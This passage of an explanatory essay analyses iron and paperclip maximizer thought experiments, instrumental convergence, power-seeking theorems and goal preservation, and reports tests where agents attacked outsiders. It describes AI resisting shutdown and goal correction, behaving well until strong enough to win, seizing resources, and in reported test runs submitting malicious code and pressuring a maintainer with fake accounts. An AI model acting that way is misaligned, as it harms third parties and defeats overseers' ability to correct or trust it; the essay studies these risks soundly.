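| Wire 10 cm long and 1 mm thick | A hollow tube with a wall one atom thick | 4 × 10³³ |
| Solid wire 10 cm long and 1 mm thick | The recipe's clip, about 0.6 grams | 3 × 10²⁷ |
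| Able to grip two sheets of paper | Perhaps a clip at one-tenth scale | 3 × 10³⁰ |

The counts for objects one atom thick are geometric upper limits, because a chain of single iron atoms would not keep its shape without support. Even if those counts can't be reached, a minimum length still leads to very thin clips, and a minimum thickness leads to hollow ones. Once the author has fixed the length, thickness and solidity, the machine can save little material except by using the tolerances, so if the rule accepts clips that are 1% underweight, every clip will be 1% underweight.

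A clause about material works the same way. The counts above are all for iron paperclips. If the definition doesn't specify a material, the machine can also use the 69% of the planet that isn't iron. If the definition requires steel but not solid steel, the machine can coat another material with a thin layer of steel.

A clause about holding paper changes the result more, depending on its wording. If each clip must be "able to hold paper", the machine would make the smallest clip that passes the gentlest test. If every clip must *actually* be holding two ordinary sheets, the machine also has to make about 10 grams of paper per clip, and paper made of pure cellulose is 44% carbon. Carbon then runs out long before iron. *The Elemental Abundances* gives an average estimate of 0.79% carbon in the core, with an uncertainty nearly as large as the estimate. That would be enough for about 3 × 10²⁴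 clips with their paper, roughly 1/500 of the number of one-gram clips that the iron alone would allow. The machine would probably make each sheet as small as the definition of "sheet" allowed.

### Thirty balls of iron

Measuring an amount of crystal gives no comparable reward for dividing it up. The score at any moment is the number of iron atoms with all eight neighbours in place. For a given amount of iron, larger pieces score slightly higher because a smaller fraction of their atoms are on the surface, where some neighbours are missing. Rearranging one-micrometre cubes into cubes a trillion times wider would raise the score by less than a tenth of a percent.

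At about that width, however, gravity can squeeze iron into the denser, twelve-neighbour form that the definition excludes. *Phase Transformation Kinetics Model for Metals* (2025) puts the start of this change in shock-compressed iron at 13 gigapascals (GPa), about 130,000 times atmospheric pressure.

The size of ball that reaches this pressure follows from a short calculation, which jetwiki's *Isolated Uniform-Density Sphere* sets out. In a ball of uniform density $\rho$, gravity at distance $r$ from the centre comes only from the matter closer in, and it equals $\frac{4\pi}{3}G\rho r$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant. Each metre of depth adds the local gravity times the density to the pressure. Adding this up from the surface, at radius $R$, to the centre gives

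$$P_c = \frac{2\pi}{3}\,G\rho^2R^2$$

The pressure at the centre of an iron ball with a density of 7,874 kg per cubic metre, in pascals, is about 0.00867 times the square of the radius in metres. It reaches 13 GPa at a radius of about 1,225 km. A ball of that size has a mass of 6.1 × 10²² kg, a little less than the Moon's, so the Earth's iron would make about 31 of them.

A single ball of all that iron would score much worse. Its radius would be about 3,840 km and its central pressure about 128 GPa. The pressure would pass 13 GPa only 200 km below the surface, so about 85% of the iron would be in the wrong form. Splitting the ball into 31 smaller ones would raise the score nearly sevenfold.

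These figures are approximate because iron compresses under pressure. The effect is small in a ball with a radius of 1,225 km. With the stiffness given in *Phase Transformation Kinetics Model for Metals*, iron at 13 GPa is about 6% denser than at the surface, which lowers the limiting radius to about 1,180 km and raises the number of balls to about 34. The effect is much larger in big planets. A class summary in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Extrasolar Planets* (2007) describes a hypothetical massive iron planet whose average density rises from 8.3 to 20.3 grams per cubic centimetre when pressure is taken into account.

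The threshold is less certain. Zarkevich and Johnson (2014), in *Coexistence pressure for a martensitic transformation from theory and experiment*, collected decades of measurements and found that the change started anywhere from 8.6 to 15.3 GPa, partly because experimenters can rarely squeeze a sample equally from all sides. They calculated that the two forms are equally stable at 8.4 GPa. Above that pressure, ordinary iron survives only because its atoms have to cross an energy barrier to rearrange. A machine that scores by the atom-second would avoid relying on that barrier for billions of years. With 8.4 GPa as the limit, the largest safe radius for a ball is about 985 km, and the Earth's iron makes about 60 balls.

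The machine would also have to build the balls slowly, because iron falling together into a ball of this size releases about 2 million joules per kilogram, more than enough to melt it.

The machine would build several dozen small moons because the definition counts only the room-temperature form of the metal. If the definition also counted the dense form, the machine could build a single cold planet instead. The choice of which forms to count therefore matters more here than it seemed to when the question was which lumps of metal to call crystalline.

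### Iron as ash, diamond as fuel

So far the machine has used only iron that already exists, but it could make more from other elements. A nucleus's *binding energy* is the energy needed to pull it apart into protons and neutrons. Binding energy per particle rises steeply from hydrogen to a peak around iron and nickel, then falls slowly towards uranium. Fusing light nuclei into iron therefore releases energy, and so does splitting heavy ones down to it. Nickel-62 is the most tightly bound nucleus, at 8.795 million electronvolts per particle, though people often give that title to iron-56, which has 8.790. But iron-56 has the lowest mass per particle, because a larger share of its particles are protons, which are lighter than neutrons. Since the energy released equals the mass lost times the speed of light squared, a machine that can also turn protons into neutrons would get the most energy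 from its matter by converting it all to iron-56.

An iron maximizer could therefore use lighter elements as fuel and keep the iron that remains. Turning hydrogen into iron releases about 0.89% of the hydrogen's mass as energy. Nobody knows how to fuse most elements on a large scale, but physics seems to permit it. Fusing the Earth's oxygen, magnesium and silicon into iron would release roughly 2 × 10³⁸ joules, nearly a million times the energy needed to pull the planet apart against its own gravity. Converting the whole planet would also more than triple its stock of iron. The Sun, with 333,000 times the Earth's mass, could supply about a million times the Earth's present iron.

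A diamond maximizer has to leave some of its fuel unburned. Each kilogram of carbon it keeps as diamond could have released another 10¹⁴ joules by fusing into iron, about as much as 25,000 tons of TNT. If it starts from hydrogen, it loses little, because fusing hydrogen into carbon already releases 87% of the energy that fusing it into iron would. But rock is mostly oxygen, magnesium, silicon and iron, which are all heavier than carbon, so turning them into carbon takes energy. Converting the whole Earth would take about 4 × 10³⁸ joules, the Sun's entire output for 30,000 years. Turning the same planet into iron would release energy, even though the two goals have nearly identical formulas.

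A machine that makes its own iron can also choose the isotope. Since neutrons don't affect the score, the same particles score 3.7% more as iron-54 than as iron-56, though fusing hydrogen into iron-54 releases about half a percent less energy. Physicists think iron-54 may eventually turn into chromium, but nobody has seen it happen, so the machine would have to weigh the extra atoms against a possible loss much later. Measuring an amount does reward making the unit smaller, but the gain is limited here because the unit is an atom and iron atoms come in only a few stable sizes.

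### What happens over very long times

If the score adds up over time, the winning world also has to last. Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, worked out what becomes of cold matter if nothing disturbs it. Atoms and nuclei can occasionally pass through an energy barrier that they lack the energy to climb, an effect called quantum tunnelling. The typical waiting time is

$$T = e^{S}\,T_0$$

where $T_0$ is the time of one natural vibration and $S$ grows with the mass of the moving object and the height and thickness of the barrier. For an iron atom changing places in a cold solid, Dyson estimated $S$ at about 200, which gives 10⁶⁵ years. Over such periods, even the most rigid object flows like a liquid.

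The atoms in a paperclip would wander until it flowed into a blob and was no longer a paperclip, so a universe of paperclips would be ruined unless something kept repairing them. Iron crystals should do much better. Their atoms would also wander, but the crystal is the arrangement with the least energy, so when one atom leaves a site, another tends to take its place. The test uses the atoms' positions over a few trillionths of a second, so these exchanges would hardly affect the result.

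Nuclei also tunnel, but far more slowly. For two nuclei fusing to form iron, $S$ is about 3,500, and Dyson concluded that all ordinary matter would turn to iron in about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ years. The same formula gives roughly 10⁵⁰⁰ years for two carbon nuclei in a cold solid, so diamonds would not last either.

Dyson's estimate assumes that protons never decay. If they do, the matter may disappear before it can become iron. *A Dying Universe* considers proton lifetimes of 10¹⁰⁰ to 10²⁰⁰ years. Dead stars would then build up some heavier nuclei before losing mass and density until fusion shut down. Experiments could hardly rule this out, because with a lifetime of 10¹⁰⁰ years, the chance that even one proton or neutron in the observable universe has decayed this way so far is about one in a trillion.

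Even if protons are stable, large lumps of iron may not last forever. *Black Dwarf Supernova in the Far Future* (2020) calculates that slow fusion into iron would lower the maximum mass a dead star can support. About 1% of today's stars would eventually exceed this limit and explode, starting in about 10¹¹⁰⁰ years. Dyson raised a more general danger, which depends on how small a black hole can be. In the case he thought most likely, everything down to the size of a person would tunnel into a black hole within about $10^{10^{26}}$ years, and only dust grains less than about a tenth of a millimetre wide would last forever.

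If Dyson was right about that, a crystal maximizer that cared about all of time should prefer dust to moons. It would lose almost nothing in surface atoms. But a grain that lasts forever scores infinitely many atom-seconds, and so does a universe full of such grains. The formula would give both the same score, so the author would have to add a time limit or some way to compare infinite totals.

### Telling a maximizer from a producer

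Another contributor to an online forum made a playful argument based on the fact that iron is nuclear ash. Any interstellar civilization, whatever its purposes, will need enormous amounts of energy. It will get this energy by fusing light elements and splitting heavy ones, which leaves iron as waste. With a tiny extra effort, it could bend the iron into attractive curves. An onlooker unaware of the civilization's noble aims would see it turning the universe into twisted pieces of iron and take it for a paperclip maximizer.

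One reply was that the civilization would go on from making iron to dropping matter into black holes, because this can release more energy than fusion. Matter spiralling into a non-rotating black hole can release about 6% of its mass as energy, and several times more if the black hole rotates rapidly, while fusing hydrogen into iron releases less than 1%. The civilization would then look to the onlooker like a black hole maximizer. The original poster conceded the point but noted that moving iron takes a lot of energy, so it might lie around for a long time before anyone collected it.

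A more basic objection was that producing something is different from maximizing it. It came in reply to the remark that humans, by the same logic, are accidental maximizers of carbon dioxide. A paperclip factory produces paperclips without being a paperclip maximizer. Humanity does many things that a carbon dioxide maximizer would not bother with, and it makes rather little of the gas for all its effort and ingenuity. Likewise, a civilization that leaves iron as waste would try to get as much use as possible out of the matter it converted, while a maximizer would take the shortest route to more iron. The objector added that if end results alone made something a maximizer, every active agent would be an entropy maximizer.

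The objector is right, and the earlier calculations suggest how an observer might distinguish an iron maximizer from a civilization seeking energy. An iron asteroid is worthless as nuclear fuel, so the civilization would fly past it. The maximizer would collect it, purify it and cool it into good crystals. It would also keep its balls of iron below the size at which iron changes form, which a civilization discarding iron as waste would have no reason to do. In each case, the evidence is what the agent gives up to get more iron or to get it in a particular form.

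Counting the iron would reveal much less because, on Dyson's estimate, an observer who arrived after 10¹⁵⁰⁰ years would find iron everywhere even if no agent had ever existed. A universe of tiny paperclips would be stronger evidence of an agent, since natural processes don't tend to bend wire into double loops. Even then, the observer could not be sure of the agent's goal, because the clips might be a civilization's way of keeping its waste tidy.

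### What the two worlds mean for people

People fare equally badly whether the maximizer turns the same iron into thirty-one dull moons or 2 × 10⁴³ microscopic clips. Most of the Earth's iron lies beneath 2,900 km of rock, so the maximizer has to take the planet apart to get all of it. It would also take the iron in human bodies, since that adds to the score, but people would already have lost the planet. Each person contains about 4 grams, so the whole population has some 32,000 tonnes, a negligible share of the Earth's stock. If the maximizer can fuse other elements, it can also use the air, the oceans and the rock as raw material.

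The size and number of the objects don't affect Yudkowsky's argument, which depends on the product being worthless. He has said that giant squiggles of nickel, each as big as a solar system, would be worth no more than tiny ones, even to someone with a very broad idea of what is valuable. A moon of pure iron likewise seems about as worthless as a cloud of invisible clips.

Arun accepts that such a machine would be catastrophic for humanity but doubts that the world after us must be barren. Making paperclips on a vast scale would take science, exploration and many intelligent machines, which might develop something like friendship, or even art. If no central authority enforced the goal, natural selection might favour machines that put fewer resources into making clips and more into copying themselves, until clip-making was a leftover habit.

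This could happen if the goal drifts, but then the machines are no longer maximizing paperclips. In the highest-scoring world, machines last only as long as their work adds more to the total than their metal would as product. Once there is nothing left to convert, the maximizer keeps what it needs to guard and repair its stock and turns the rest, including any machines that had become friends, into iron crystals or paperclips.

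## Why both goals lead to taking resources and resisting change

An iron maximizer and a paperclip maximizer would turn the Earth into different things, but both would start by taking control of it. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, an idea the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources, unless their designers deliberately counteracted these tendencies. Even a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off, because it could not win games while it was off.

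In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom listed five such instrumental goals: staying in existence, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He claimed only that these help with a wide range of goals and situations, so an agent might still give up its own existence if a successor would serve the goal better. *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, adds that strategies become more alike as agents become more skilled. For example, two very strong chess engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve a problem the same way, because weak engines have quirks that affect their play.

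### From the goal to the means

Suppose that an agent has a chance $p$ of getting an amount $V$ of whatever it values, and that some extra step would raise the chance to $p'$ at a cost of $c$, measured in the same units. The step is worth taking if

$$(p' - p)\,V > c$$

The final goal affects this comparison only through $V$ and $c$. For an iron maximizer, the Earth alone makes $V$ about 1.9 × 10²⁴ kg, and a paperclip maximizer that needs steel has the same metal at stake. When $V$ is that large, nearly any step that improves the odds is worth its cost. (Whether a quota would make $V$ small enough to change this is a separate question.)

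Both machines would first need energy. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2.5 × 10³² joules, which is the Sun's total output for a week. At humanity's rate of energy use, about 20 trillion watts, the job would take some 400 billion years. Either machine would therefore need a vastly larger power supply than ours before it could reach most of the iron, and the obvious source is the Sun. Up to this point, the plans for iron and for paperclips would be nearly identical.

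Both machines also need the same technology, such as sunlight collectors, factories that can build more factories, and a way to lift rock into space. Better research methods help with all of these. The iron maximizer would eventually need to know how to cool a small moon slowly, and the paperclip maximizer how to bend a wire five nanometres thick, but neither has much use for this specialized knowledge until the shared work is done.

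Survival matters because the machine expects to do the work itself. If people have a 1% chance of switching it off before it collects anything, the expected loss is 1.9 × 10²² kg of iron, about a quarter of the Moon's mass. Even if the chance were one in 10¹⁶, the expected loss would be about 190,000 tonnes, roughly six times the iron in all human bodies, so people would matter far more to its goal as a threat than as a source of metal.

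A paperclip maximizer might wait before attacking people. Suppose its score adds up over a billion years. Waiting a thousand years would lose only a millionth of the total, so the machine should wait if that lowers its chance of failure by more than one in a million. A maximizer that expects to lose a fight today has good reason to behave well until it would win, so good behaviour from a weak machine is poor evidence about its goal.

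The last instrumental goal is keeping the final goal unchanged. An agent that considers exchanging its utility function $U$ for another one, $W$, has to compare two futures, and the only standard it has for comparing them is $U$:

$$E[U \mid \text{keep } U] \quad \text{against} \quad E[U \mid \text{switch to } W]$$

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers a paperclip maximizer that wonders whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. The machine would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which in most situations is the one it already has. It would resist programmers who wanted to correct its goal for the same reason.

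The argument holds only if more of the product is always better, the agent plans far ahead, and taking resources works better than asking for them. A paperclip maximizer with no more power than a small firm would buy its wire like anyone else. Convergent goals also don't show that an agent's final goal is bad. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on LessWrong, notes that both Omohundro and Bostrom considered them consistent with safe and beneficial AIs. A machine whose only goal was to cure diseases would still seek more computers. The danger comes from combining convergent goals with a final goal that gives no weight to the people in the way.

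### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a result about goals in general. Their agent acts in a world with a finite number of states, such as "switched off" or "in control of a factory". A reward function $R$ gives each state a number. The agent knows how the world works and follows the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies their value by a factor $\gamma$.

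They define the power of a state, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there on average if nobody yet knew its goal:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_{R}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the highest expected total reward an agent with reward function $R$ can get starting from state $s$, and $E_R$ averages over many possible reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

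The theorems rest on a symmetry. If the futures open to an agent that stays on include a copy of those open to an agent that shuts down, with the states relabelled, and some others besides, then an optimal agent that cares mostly about the long run will stay on under most reward functions. "Most" here means that when the numbers in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least half of the resulting functions favour staying on, leaving ties aside.

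A small example shows where this comes from. If the machine accepts shutdown, it ends in one state. If it stays on, it can choose among three lasting outcomes: a world of iron moons, a world of paperclips, or the world as it is. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and an outcome that requires staying on gets it in the other 18. With $n$ outcomes on that side instead of three, the share is

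$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With a million outcomes available, all but about one in a million of the shuffled goals favour staying on. The iron goal and the paperclip goal differ only in which state gets the highest number, and both are among the goals that favour staying on.

The proof covers optimal agents that fully understand a finite world. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later showed that similar results hold for any decision-making method that someone can redirect from one outcome to another by changing a parameter, even if its decisions are far from optimal.

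Critics object less to the proofs than to what people infer from them. Shuffling gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight, but developers don't choose an AI's goal that way, and training might favour the rare goals that give an agent no reason to avoid shutdown. The theorems don't cover whether training produces an agent with a stable reward function, and Turner has warned against using them as evidence that real trained systems will seek power. Power in the formula also means having options, which an agent can sometimes get without taking anything from anyone.

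Another limit is that the symmetry can disappear if a goal can score whole histories of actions and observations instead of states of the world, because each first action may lead to just as many histories as any other. Turner also pointed this out. This limit matters little for the iron and paperclip goals, since both are about what the world contains.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by supposing that an agent's desires are random and asking which choices instrumental reasoning would then favour. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's desires, and towards choices that allow more options later. He found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the three biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

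That seems fair for random goals. For the two goals here, we don't need a theorem about averages, because we can tell directly from the amounts of iron and energy what each machine would gain. The general results matter more for Yudkowsky's version of the problem, in which nobody knows what goal a machine has ended up with.

### Whether a clever machine would see that paperclips are pointless

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the case for danger uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. As Häggström reports their argument, a machine needs general intelligence to escape human control, which means matching or beating people in every relevant area of thought. The orthogonality thesis uses a narrower sense, skill at reaching whatever goal one has. Ethics is an area of thought, so a machine that surpassed us in everything would surpass us at ethics, work out that killing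 everyone for paperclips is wrong, and choose a better goal.

Müller and Cannon ask which of four claims a defender of the paperclip story would make: that the machine can't reflect on its goals, that it can but never does, that it reflects but never revises them, or that it revises them but doesn't act on the result. Häggström rejects the first because it contradicts the definition of superintelligence, and the last because an AI's goal is what it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often such a machine would reflect, but argues that reflection would rarely lead it to revise its final goal, since it would judge each alternative by the number of paperclips that would result.

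Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary that a machine built to win at the board game Go could think "I cannot win if I am turned off" but not "killing all humans has negative utility". Häggström replies that the machine could consider the second thought but would reject it as false. For this machine, "negative utility" means winning fewer games, so killing everyone has zero utility if it still wins just as many. More intelligence makes the machine less likely to accept a false statement.

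The biologist Patrik Lindenfors similarly asked Häggström why the machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

This answer defends the thought experiment by definition, which is legitimate but leaves open whether any real machine would have such a rigid goal. Human goals are much less fixed. Häggström thinks this may reflect confusion about what we want rather than greater intelligence, and compares the machine's steadiness to that of a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. But an AI trained on human writing might be confused in the same way. Häggström also concedes that moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's goals, leaves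 part of the question unsettled. Müller and Cannon have therefore not shown that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is impossible, though Häggström's argument doesn't establish that one is likely.

### When a machine would rewrite its own goal

Some machines would have a good reason to change their goals, even judged by the goals they already have. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer, reads its source code and offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. Accepting leads to more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal, even though the heap, at a gram per paperclip, is only one part in 20 billion of what the Earth's iron could supply.

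Häggström notes that the example works under the two classical theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory. It seems to fail under functional decision theory, a newer and disputed proposal that its supporters designed partly to make agents immune to blackmail. Nobody has a reason to blackmail an agent that is known to refuse all such threats.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, turn this into a general challenge. A promise or threat has little effect if everyone can see that the agent won't want to carry it out when the time comes. Suppose Alice could help a paperclip maximizer make 100 tonnes of clips in return for 10 tonnes of steel. Once she has helped, giving her the steel would only reduce the number of clips. Alice can foresee this, so she doesn't help and the machine gets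 nothing. Now suppose the machine adds a term to its utility function that subtracts the equivalent of 20 tonnes of clips if it breaks a promise, and lets Alice inspect the change. Giving her the steel now scores 90, while keeping it scores 80. The machine will therefore keep its promise, so Alice helps, and it ends up with 90 tonnes of clips instead of none.

An agent will change its own utility function only if three conditions hold. It must expect to do better by its *old* utility function, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of the new function. Miller and colleagues distinguish three settings. A machine that is by far the most powerful agent has no reason to change its goal. One that faces a few powerful others will make some changes. One that competes with many equals at the edge of survival will give up nearly all of its original goal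 for one that helps it bargain.

How strongly a machine resists a change of goal depends partly on how much the new goal would happen to satisfy the old one. Suppose an iron maximizer considers becoming a paperclip maximizer, and the definition of a paperclip requires steel wire at least five nanometres thick. After the switch, it would produce clouds of tiny clips. Perhaps a fifth of their iron atoms would be on a surface or beside a flaw, but the rest would still count as crystal under the old goal. The switch would therefore be worthwhile if it persuaded an ally to help the machine collect 30% more iron. A paperclip maximizer that became an iron maximizer would build moons and hardly any paperclips, so no amount of extra iron could make up for the change.

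People could benefit from such bargains only while they had something to offer or threaten and could read the machine's goal. Once the machine was strong enough to ignore them, it would have no reason to make new concessions, although any real change it had already made would remain. The early period, when people still have the off switch, is therefore much more important than the paperclip story suggests.

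### Helpers that the machine cannot control

The economist Joshua Gans gives a different reason why the machine might not seek more power. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), he considers a paperclip AI that can gain power only by developing another AI that is good at acquiring it. The new AI might keep the resources for its own purposes, so the paperclip AI would face the same control problem that people face with AI. It might therefore rationally decide not to build the new AI.

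Gans shows only that this can happen under certain designs for self-improvement. If the machine can improve its own planning without changing its goal, it doesn't need a second agent. It might also be good at building loyal helpers, since we're assuming it is better than people at research. The iron maximizer has an advantage because it can give a helper its goal as a short formula about nuclei and distances. But the formula isn't enough if the helper acquires its goals through training, as today's AI systems do. The machine then has to solve the same problem that Yudkowsky thinks people can't yet solve.

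Gans's point gets stronger the harder AI is to control, which makes it a useful counterweight to the most pessimistic forecasts. But it offers limited comfort, because a patient maximizer loses very little by waiting and could spend centuries on the control problem before going ahead. The machine would also have a strong motive to stop people from building a powerful rival, and might take a good deal of control over the world to do it.

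### Whether markets and rivals would restrain it

Economists already have a theory of agents who pursue a narrow objective and harm others, such as a factory that profits while polluting a river used by people downstream. In *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) treat many of the standard AI disasters as variations on this problem and propose charging learning agents for the harm they do. An authority could price each unit of harm, but it would need to know how much the harm is worth. Alternatively, it could issue a fixed number of permits and let the agents trade them.

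Their proposal builds on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which every agent reports how much it values each possible decision. The mechanism chooses the decision with the highest total value. Agent $i$ then pays

$$p_i = S_i(d') - S_i(d)$$

where $S_i(x)$ is the total value of decision $x$ to everyone except agent $i$, $d$ is the decision actually made, and $d'$ is the one that would have been best for the others. The payment is the difference between what the others could have had without agent $i$ and what they get with it.

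Suppose a paperclip maker wants to turn a town's reservoir into a factory, and the reservoir is worth $8 million to the townspeople. If the factory is worth $5 million to the maker, the reservoir stays. If it is worth $10 million, the factory goes ahead and the maker pays $8 million, which is exactly the harm to the town. The maker can't gain by lying about the factory's value, because lying would only lead to decisions that are worse for it.

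A mechanism like this could do good among agents of roughly equal strength that operate under laws. It doesn't answer the paperclip argument, which concerns a machine that can take the reservoir without paying. Ng and colleagues' mechanism works only if something makes agents submit to it, and a superintelligence without rivals would have to submit voluntarily. Even a machine that followed the rules could ruin people if it became rich enough to outbid them for everything. The $8 million in the example also goes to the mechanism, so the town loses its water without compensation unless somebody passes the money on.

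A paperclip maximizer surrounded by equally powerful machines couldn't take the whole planet. But those rivals would have their own reasons for stopping it, which needn't include protecting people. For example, an iron maximizer and a maximizer of steel paperclips could agree to turn the Earth into tiny clips, which would give the iron maximizer roughly four-fifths of what it wanted. People would be safe only if some powerful party to the agreement cared about them.

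### What tests of current models have found

Experiments can help show whether today's AI systems behave this way. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, published by Yufei He and colleagues in 2025, introduced a set of test tasks called InstrumentalEval. The researchers compared language models trained directly to reach goals by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on people's ratings of their answers. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for successful behaviour so that it repeats it. They expected the goal-trained models to pursue more instrumental goals that nobody had asked for. In one early case, a model asked to make money tried to copy itself.

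Copying oneself is the kind of behaviour Omohundro predicted, though a language model's training data also includes many stories in which machines do it. The models in that study are now old. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, trained models in four games with hidden loopholes, including one where they could tamper with their own reward and one where they graded themselves. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. This supports the claim that training for reward can teach a model unwanted ways of getting it, but cheating in a game is much narrower than acquiring resources in general.

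Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, describes an incident outside the laboratory. The maintainer of a free software library rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a change of mind. Damaging the maintainer's reputation was presumably a means of getting the contribution accepted rather than a goal in itself.

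The best-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve protected data. It ran this challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Mythos 5 ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic applies to its general releases.

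In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer was not involved in the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in a simulation. They edited the model's progress notes, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real outsider. After about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

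They then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios in which attacking an outsider would help with the task. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
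| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

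The low figures for the newer Anthropic models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because the models may have improved or may have recognized the test. They suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered this in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because the model stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.5's perfect score is less reassuring given its reasons, since a more capable model might have overcome the obstacles that stopped it.

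Some of this does resemble a maximizer's behaviour. Mythos 5 used the maintainer only as a way into the network, so the harm was a means to an end, as in the paperclip story. Lacking an email account often hindered it more than lacking permission did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which concerns similar incidents in cybersecurity tests, names "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" as one of two alignment problems behind them. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles.

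Mythos 5's behavior differed greatly from a maximizer's, though. Its task had an end, and nothing in the findings suggests that it would have kept gaining access to computers once it had the data. It was not protecting itself from shutdown or defending its goal against change. The added instruction not to attack also stopped it in 22 of 25 replays, whereas a maximizer would have treated such an instruction as an obstacle. *Power seeking agents will likely be developed*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that current language models have a limited drive for power because they mostly imitate the text they learned from, and that reinforcement learning on long tasks will change this.

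Mythos 5's reasoning is the part of the record that least resembles a maximizer's. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. Every argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was part of the simulation, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. A paperclip maximizer would want accurate beliefs, because mistakes would mean fewer paperclips. It also wouldn't need the excuse, because its score wouldn't depend on whether the people it harmed were real.

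## Whether limiting the goal removes the danger

Both machines keep taking resources because a larger total always scores higher. If $U = N$, where $N$ is the number of paperclips, the billionth clip adds as much as the first, and the same is true of each kilogram of iron crystal. The obvious fix is to ask for a limited amount.

### A quota

An order for a million paperclips could have the utility function

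$$U = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } N \geq 1{,}000{,}000\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The expected utility of a plan is then the probability that it leads to at least a million clips. The machine makes the clips, counts them and is 99.9999% sure that the order is complete.

A person would stop there. A maximizer compares stopping, which scores 0.999999, with building better inspection equipment, which might raise the probability to 0.9999999. It builds the equipment, even for this tiny gain, because its goal gives steel, electricity and land no value except as means of completing the order. The same reasoning then applies to the next improvement.

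Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that an AI with a limited goal may always prefer carrying on to halting, because it can always assign some probability to having hallucinated the paperclips or having false memories of making them. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, makes the same argument about an order for only ten paperclips.

The machine could soon make enough spare clips to make up for faulty ones. If 1% of clips are faulty at random, making 1.1% more than a million leaves less than one chance in 10¹⁵ of having fewer than a million good ones. The remaining uncertainty is about problems that would affect all the clips, such as a broken counting camera. Extra clips can't resolve that uncertainty, but extra sensors and computers might reduce it, so the machine could still turn the Earth into equipment for examining a million paperclips.

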